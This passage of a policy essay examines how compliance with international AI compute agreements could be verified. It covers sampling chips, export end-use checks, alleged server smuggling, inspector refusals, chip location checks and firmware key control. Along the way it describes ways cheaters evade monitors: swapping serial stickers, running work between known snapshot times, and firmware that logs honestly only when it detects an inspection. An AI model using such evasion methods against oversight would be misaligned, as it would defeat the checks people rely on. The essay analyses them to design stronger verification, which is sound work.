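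An inspector can detect a forbidden run by examining a fairly small sample of chips. Suppose a company secretly uses 10,000 of its 100,000 chips for the run, and each of those chips keeps a snapshot of it. An inspector who examines 50 random chips has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one snapshot. If the run used only 1,000 chips, the chance would be about 39%, and the inspector would need to examine about 300 chips to raise it to 95%. These figures assume that the inspector chooses the chips. A bribed inspector could let the company's staff choose chips that weren't used for the run, and would then find nothing even though every log was genuine.

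Shavit acknowledges that the method would miss small training runs, and that many chips already sold lack the security features it needs. Later proposals therefore add checks that don't rely on the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that rival governments jointly monitor data centre entrances for chips going in or out, and that inspectors install their own cameras inside. It estimates that the joint monitoring of entrances could be ready in less than two years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds checks of building designs, like those nuclear inspectors already make, to rule out hidden rooms full of chips. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require continuous monitoring of declared data centres, including their power use, heat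 and network traffic.

Simple versions of some of these checks exist, but nobody yet runs the full system. The table shows how developed each step was by December 2026 and whom a cheater might try to corrupt.

| Step | What exists | Who could be bribed or pressured |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking sales and shipments | Export licences, customs papers and sellers' records | Resellers who name a false buyer, and customs officers or clearance agents who accept false papers |
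| Counting chips on site | Visits by American officials and by the companies that sell the chips | Data-centre staff who prepare the site, and the inspectors |
| Reporting a chip's location electronically | An Nvidia tool, which the company is about to require for some foreign customers | Installers, and whoever runs the system or holds its keys |
| Watching entrances and machine rooms | Data centres' own cameras and guards, with joint monitoring only proposed | Guards, and technicians who maintain the cameras |
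| Measuring power, heat and network traffic | Operators' own meters, with use by treaty inspectors only proposed | Engineers who install and calibrate the meters |
| Matching stored weights to training records | Proposed only | The developer's staff, the chip's manufacturer, and inspectors who choose the sample |

An inspector's own government could interfere at any of these steps. It might tell its inspectors to overlook a violation by an ally, or to exaggerate one by a rival.

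### How American officials check exported chips

The closest thing to compute inspection today is the work of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. The bureau makes end-use checks to see whether goods have gone where the exporter said they would.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, covering all controlled exports, not just chips. Officers made only 54 of the checks before approving a licence and the other 1,786 after the goods had shipped. A bad result after shipment can lead to a prosecution but may come too late to recover the chips. Tom's Hardware reported in *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* that two approved buyers had empty offices and unknown addresses,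 which a visit beforehand might have revealed.

Export control officers at American embassies and consulates made about 88% of the checks, or roughly 1,600. The bureau had about a dozen of these officers in 2024. If the number was similar in 2025, each officer averaged around 135 checks that year, often in several countries. The bureau has asked for 40 more officers in its 2027 budget, according to a commentary on Mondaq.

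The officers have no police powers abroad, so they need the host government's cooperation and usually arrange a visit with the company in advance. In China, the commerce ministry schedules the visit and sends its own officials along. A government that wants to protect a company can delay the visit. Since October 2022, the bureau's policy has been to restrict exports to a company if its government prevents a check for 60 days, and to tighten the restrictions after another 60. This gives the company a reason to press its government to allow the visit, but 60 days is also long enough to move a warehouse full of servers.

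The bureau also has conflicts of interest. Its legal duties include promoting American leadership in technology as well as controlling exports, as a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) points out. In its annual report, the bureau also takes credit for helping to negotiate AI partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. An officer who found chips missing in either country would be reporting the failure of a deal the bureau had helped to make. Nobody has shown that these conflicts have made any check less rigorous, but they are a reason for someone outside the bureau to repeat a sample of the checks.

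### The fake servers

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, the general manager of its Taiwan office and an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that they sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a Southeast Asian company, which posed as the final user and sent many of them on to China in unmarked boxes. It alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025.

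Super Micro's compliance staff grew suspicious as the orders rose, and put shipments on hold while they audited the buyer. In August 2025 they recorded 2,107 servers, but prosecutors say they were looking at replicas that did not work. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), a camera recorded the broker, Willy Sun, and others using a hair dryer to loosen and move serial-number stickers on 18 December, the day before a Commerce Department inspection. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while pretending to work for the buyer's law firm.

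The Justice Department's account of the case does not accuse any Commerce officer of taking a bribe. Smugglers who knew when the officer was coming, and expected the officer to check stickers, could hope to pass the inspection without paying one. But the indictment says that, for the company's own audit, the Taiwan manager arranged for a "friendly" auditor, controlled what auditors could see and helped to produce false leases for data-centre space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* recounts that one auditor who should have been inspecting a site was elsewhere, enjoying himself at the buyer's expense. If that is true, the auditor received a favour in exchange for a softened check, or something very close to it.

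Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the Taiwan manager is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says the men deceived it.

In a second case, in Taiwan, a site check may never have happened. In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung charged eight people, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), or nine, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). The prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with advanced Nvidia chips ended up in China. An Nvidia manager allegedly reported that a site verification was complete although the site had no power. The other defendants include staff of a data centre, a distributor and a customs-clearance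 business, so prosecutors believe the scheme had help at almost every step between the seller and the supposed user.

In both cases the seller was checking its own customer. The buyer was paying for the servers, which gave the seller's staff a much stronger reason to be lenient than an audit fee would have. In the inequality for a corrupt deal, R is usually an auditor's future fees, but here it could include commission on hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. A seller's checks are still useful, because the seller knows its products and customers, but the supervisor should treat those checks as a client-pays audit.

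The other American cases mostly involved deception before any inspector arrived. Prosecutors in Tampa describe a buyer that presented itself as a property company but had never completed a property deal. Prosecutors in Houston allege that people at a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a brand that did not exist. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) says that an investigation announced in December 2025 broke up a network behind at least $160 million in chip exports, and that recent cases often involve front companies in third countries.

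These cases suggest some cheap improvements. An inspector could choose servers at random, switch them on and request a digitally signed reply from their chips, which a replica could not produce. Testing one server would have been enough if every server in the warehouse was fake, and testing 30 would have found at least one fake 96% of the time if a tenth were. A call to the electricity company would also have made the false leases easier to expose. A server with eight of these chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so running 2,107 of them would take some 21 megawatts, more than an ordinary warehouse's power supply can provide.

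### When a state can refuse an inspector

An international agreement on AI would need inspectors whom rival governments were willing to admit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, lets states refuse individual inspectors. Under its standard agreement, a state may object to an inspector when the agency proposes them or at any later time, without having to show that the inspector did anything wrong.

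States can reject individual nuclear inspectors, which is reasonable when a state sincerely suspects that an inspector is a spy. But the rule also lets a state remove inspectors who are good at their jobs. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said they made up about a third of its most experienced group for the country. He condemned the decision but could not reverse it. Other inspectors who hope to keep working in a country might take such a removal as a warning.

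Several things limit the damage. A state that refuses an inspector can't choose the replacement, so it can't appoint a friend. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the agency's governing board can take up the matter, and it can report a state to the UN Security Council for breaking its agreement. The agency also has evidence beyond one person's word, because it uses cameras and seals and its inspectors wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. They send the samples to laboratories in several countries under code numbers, so that a laboratory doesn't know where a sample came from and can't easily favour one state.

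Compute inspection would be more vulnerable to states refusing inspectors because its hardest tasks depend on fewer people. Suppose an agency has 40 inspectors who can count chips, but only six who can find a hidden training run in a data centre's records. A state could refuse those six and still truthfully say it had accepted most of the agency's inspectors. An agreement could limit each state to two refusals a year and require the agency to replace anyone refused with someone who has the same skills. It could also let refused specialists examine copies of the records from outside the country.

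### Replacing the person who reports the reading

If inspectors can be fooled, refused access or bribed, instruments might do better. The best evidence that instruments can make reporting more honest comes from China's air pollution monitors. Local officials used to handle the readings, and high pollution readings could hurt their careers. In the early 2010s the central government began installing automatic monitors that sent data directly to it.

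*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, a 2022 paper by Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu, compared readings from 654 monitoring stations just before and just after automation. Recorded levels of PM10, a measure of particles in the air, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Satellite data showed no similar jump, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. Some of the rise could reflect differences between the old and new equipment, but officials clearly had the opportunity and motive to lower the old figures. People searched online for face masks and air filters more often after the change, which suggests that the earlier figures had misled them about the danger.

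Reports became more accurate when the central government automated the readings that people used to write down, but anyone who wanted cleaner figures could still tamper with the air going into the instruments. In Xi'an, an environmental official kept a key to a monitoring station after helping to move it, and memorised the password to its computer. In early 2016 he and a colleague repeatedly went in and stuffed cotton into the air sampler. Others later deleted the security video. A court sent the officials to prison in 2017.

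An instrument can also change the behaviour of the people it monitors if its readings have consequences. For their 2012 paper *Incentives Work*, Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan tested this in single-teacher rural schools near Udaipur. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, using a camera whose date and time the teacher could not change. Teachers' pay depended on the number of days with valid photographs. Teacher absence, measured by separate unannounced visits, fell from 42% to 21%.

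Seva Mandir, which ran these schools, also monitored the government nurses whose absences local officials learned to excuse. Both schemes recorded attendance reliably, but the teachers' scheme worked better, probably because Seva Mandir employed the teachers and set their pay, so no outside official could grant them exempt days. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan attribute most of the teachers' improvement to the money rather than to the feeling of being watched. Similarly, a sealed camera in a data centre would do little if the supervisor could not punish the violations it recorded.

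### Known schedules and software that recognises a test

Even an accurate instrument measures only while it is on. Many American air monitors used to record particle pollution once every six days, on dates the government published in advance. In a 2021 paper, *Unwatched Pollution*, Eric Zou compared these dates with satellite data and found that the air over monitored areas was about 1.6% dirtier on days when the monitors were off. The difference was largest where an area risked breaking federal limits. Local governments also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that some of them helped coordinate the temporary improvement.

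This average effect is small, partly because a city cannot switch its traffic and factories on and off at will. But a data centre can stop one job and start another within minutes. If its operator knew that chips saved their snapshots at noon, it could run the forbidden work at other times and lose very little. The chips would have to save snapshots at random times, without the operator being able to tell when one was coming.

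Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests without needing to know the schedule or bribe the laboratory staff. Its diesel cars carried software that recognised an official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test, so accurate laboratory equipment recorded low emissions. On the road, the cars could emit up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

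Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by driving cars fitted with portable equipment on ordinary roads, and published their work in 2014. American regulators then ran their own tests, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015. The second measurement worked because it used different equipment, in conditions the software did not recognise as a test.

A chip that logs its own activity could have the same flaw, since its firmware might keep accurate logs only when it detected an inspector's request. Comparing the logs with measurements of the building's power use and network traffic would help, because those measurements do not pass through the chip. If the logs show that half the chips were idle on a day when the data centre drew full power, the discrepancy needs an explanation. The comparison is most useful when different organisations make and install the chips and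 the meters, so that corrupting one does not corrupt the other.

### Chips that report where they are

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the location and identity of Nvidia's products. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia will keep visiting customers' sites.

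Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described one way to verify a chip's location in their 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, a round trip of at least 17 milliseconds, so a reply to a Singapore server in under 17 milliseconds would prove that the chip was not in Shenzhen. A slower reply would be inconclusive, because the network might just be busy.

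With this kind of check, nobody has to trust a sticker, a shipping document or an inspector's count. It can also run every hour instead of once a year, without giving anyone time to prepare a warehouse. But several people could still corrupt it:

- The manufacturer puts the secret key in the chip. An employee who kept a copy could sell it, and a cheap device in Singapore could then reply on behalf of a chip in China.
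- Installers and technicians have the chip in their hands. With enough time and equipment, they might extract the key themselves.
- The operators of the timing servers could record a slow reply as a fast one, or move a server without telling anyone.
- The staff who handle alarms could excuse a chip that stops replying.

Judging why a chip has stopped reporting may be the easiest part of an inspector's job to corrupt. Chips break, and owners switch them off or put them in storage. If 2% of 100,000 chips stopped reporting on a given day, someone would have to decide which of 2,000 explanations to believe. A bribed official would only need to accept a false repair record. The supervisor could make this harder by requiring owners to show the chip within a week, and by having someone inspect a random sample of those reported broken.

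Fleet Intelligence leaves much of this to Nvidia, which makes the chips, supplies the software and earns money from the customers it monitors. Nvidia has published the software's code, which lets outsiders look for flaws, but they would also need to know that a data centre was running the same code. The chips could send their signed replies directly to the supervisor, as China's monitors send readings to the central government, so that Nvidia's staff could not discard inconvenient replies.

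A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A company in China can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and a location check will correctly show that they are in Malaysia. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules meant to close this gap. They require licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except to buyers with headquarters in the United States. An inspector enforcing rules on remote use would need customer records as well as locations, and would have to find out who was behind each customer.

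### Who holds the keys to a sealed log

Shavit's weight snapshots would record what a chip had done. A digital signature would show whether anyone had altered a snapshot after the chip saved it. A developer's staff could not invent a harmless history for the inspector, and a bribed inspector could not change the snapshots without leaving evidence. The inspector could still ignore what the snapshots showed, so a second person should be able to read them later.

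The signature is only as trustworthy as the people who control the firmware and the keys. Anyone who can approve a firmware update could make a million chips stop saving snapshots of a particular model, which would be worth far more to a cheat than bribing one inspector at one data centre. Replacing hundreds of inspectors with a few engineers leaves fewer people to bribe but makes bribing each of them more valuable.

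Splitting the power to approve an update would help. If the manufacturer, the supervisor and a foreign government each held one key and an update needed all three, a cheat would have to corrupt all of them, but any one of them could block an urgent security fix. If any two keys were enough, fixes would be easier to approve, but a manufacturer and its home government could approve an update without the third party.

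Some developers make the problem worse by designing their own chips. Google, for example, trains its models largely on its own chips. If it also wrote the firmware that logged its training runs, it would be in the same position as Volkswagen, whose software controlled how its cars behaved during tests. An independent laboratory would need to examine the design and take apart chips chosen at random from those in use, because a sample selected by Google would show only that some of its chips work as claimed.

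### Secrets, spies and mixed teams

Developers have good reason to fear inspection. A model's weights may have cost billions of dollars to produce, and a thief who copied them could use the model without training it. Governments also worry about military secrets. The fear of spying has some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

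Shavit's proposals include showing inspectors less. The developer would first hand over a hash of each training record, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if they are altered. The hash reveals almost nothing about the contents but stops the developer from substituting a different record later. Both sides could then check the training on a secure computer inside the data centre, which would report only whether the weights matched the record. Each side might suspect the other of tampering with this computer, so they could buy several identical machines, pick one at random for the inspection and let each side take apart one of the others.

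Security specialists also object that monitoring equipment gives attackers something new to break into. A system that records the location of every advanced chip would be a valuable target in a war. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in its chips, and Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors or kill switches. A location check that only responds to a timing signal is less dangerous than one that can also disable the chip, so separating the two functions would partly address the objection. It would also give foreign buyers less reason to block the location reports.

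Sites that still need human inspectors could use mixed teams from rival states. A data centre seeking a false pass would have to satisfy both an American and a Chinese inspector, and each inspector's government might reward them for exposing the other side. There is some precedent for accepting a rival's inspectors. Shavit notes that Russia allowed American inspections of its missiles under the START treaties in exchange for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

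Pairing inspectors from rival countries protects against a lenient report better than against an unfair one. An inspector under pressure from home might invent a violation or block an honest finding against their own side. Each inspector should therefore be able to file a separate report, with the same signed measurements attached, so that neither can veto the other and a third party can check both. Mixed teams would also fail if both governments wanted to hide the same thing. If Washington and Beijing had each secretly exceeded an agreed limit, their inspectors might overlook both violations. Including an inspector from a country without a large AI industry would make that harder, as long as neither government could choose or dismiss that person.
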